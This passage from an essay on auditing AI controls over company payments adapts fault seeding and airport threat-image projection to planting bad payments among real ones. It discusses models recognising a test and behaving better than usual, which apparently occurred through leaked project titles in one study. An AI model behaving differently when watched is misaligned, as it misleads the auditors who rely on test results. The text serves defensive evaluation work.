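Software engineers have used seeded errors for decades. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) derives confidence limits for Mills's method, in which testers insert known errors at random and then search for them along with the program's own errors. In an exercise from Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, testers seed 100 errors and find 73 of them, along with 219 real ones. If they found the same share of both, the program had 219 / 0.73 = 300 real errors, of which 81 are still undiscovered.

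The answer depends on the seeded errors being as hard to find as the real ones. John Knight, who had tested N-version programming with Leveson, examined such assumptions with Ammann in *An Experimental Evaluation of Simple Methods for Seeding Program Errors* (1985). *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* summarises an experiment with 17 separately written programs that did the same job. The experimenters made 408 versions, each with one seeded error, and measured how long each ran before it failed.

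Both seeded and real errors ranged from easy to very hard to find, which supports the idea that they are roughly comparable. But errors of the same type differed widely in difficulty, and a seeded error occasionally corrected an existing one. A payment auditor should therefore write many examples of each type and put only one fault in each payment. Using Mills's formula to estimate how many real bad payments the company has missed would also be unwise, since nobody has shown that invented payments are as hard to catch as a real thief's.

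Airport security offers a precedent for testing people during their normal work. *Aviation Security*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a system that adds images of fictional guns and explosives to X-rays of real passengers' bags. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) requires managers to review the results every month, and screeners who find less than a secret target share of these images must take more training.

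These images test one control. The TSA also had role players carry prohibited items through checkpoints, in roughly 6,500 tests a year, and separate teams tested the equipment and procedures along with the screeners. A screener's score on planted images doesn't show whether a weapon would get through the whole checkpoint. For the same reason, an auditor of AI controls should test single controls first and then the whole stack. The role-player results are classified, so outsiders can't compare them with the scores on planted images.

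The image programme had two weaknesses that could easily recur in a company. First, GAO found that airports had not sent complete results to the national database in any of the years it examined, which limited what the TSA could learn from them. The TSA issued new procedures in October 2016. The second weakness is a lack of realism. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) notes that visible artifacts and implausible scenarios can make planted images look false, which could make the programme less effective.

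A company could copy the idea by adding a few seeded drafts to its employees' daily work, as long as a separate program blocks those payments before they reach the bank. Employees would then see bad drafts at closer to the normal rate, which an isolated test can't easily reproduce.

### Limits of the test

An auditor can seed only the faults they think of. If nobody imagines a thief who opens an account in an approved supplier's name, no test payment will cover that fraud. To depend less on one person's imagination, the auditor can draw on past losses, near misses and cases from other companies, and ask people who don't know the controls to write some of the payments. With forced approval, the auditor at least doesn't have to guess why the model failed.

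The stand-in also differs from the real fault. A bias towards round totals may spread through the process differently from a gap in tax knowledge, and a planted fault may give the assistant's tools instructions that no stand-in would. An auditor can use the results of step 5 to find a dependency, but not to estimate how often a real failure would act through it.

A model might recognise the test and behave better than usual. Yang checked every prompt for 17 words that might give the study away and found none, but the software that ran the judges had added nine titles to their background instructions. The titles named the project and the two test conditions. When Yang repeated the run without the titles, the three judges gave the same verdict as before on 85% to 95% of the cases in the third set, and no main conclusion changed.

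That result is reassuring about one leak, but it doesn't show how a model would behave if it knew an auditor was watching. The auditor should therefore use the company's normal accounts, instructions and document formats, and mix seeded payments with real ones. Forcing approval removes much of the problem, since a marked control can't improve its score by behaving well. Control (c) still can, so the auditor should trust its catches less than those of a fixed rule.

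An auditor can do some of these steps with limited access to providers' models. Forcing approvals requires no help from the provider, and the replacement requires only an account with a second provider. For the stand-in, the auditor can use a model with downloadable weights if the company's software can run it. The full lineage is harder to get, so companies should ask for it before they sign a contract. They can also request a fixed version, as Yang did in one repeat. Even then, a provider may withhold answers. On another set of cases, a filter blocked all the responses in four of Yang's batches. The auditor has to report such gaps, because the blocked cases may differ from the rest.

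Finally, the auditor's own AI tools may share the base model. If that model writes the seeded payments, it may produce mostly the kinds of error it can detect, and the stack will look better than it is. If it also labels which payments are wrong, its mistakes will be scored as correct. Zhao and colleagues warn that anyone who labels data and audits it with the same model "is grading that model's own outputs". In their data, a permission counted as unneeded only if two models agreed that it was, so either model would have found 100% of the unneeded permissions if tested on that data.

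The auditor can avoid most of this by writing down the correct verdict when creating each payment, before any model sees it. A short program can then check whether the payment went out. If the auditor needs a model to produce thousands of invoices, that model should come from a different lineage, and people should check a random sample. The calculations also need a second check, because the same assistant may have written their code. Yang used a separate program to recompute six of the main results, and withdrew seven draft conclusions after these and other checks.
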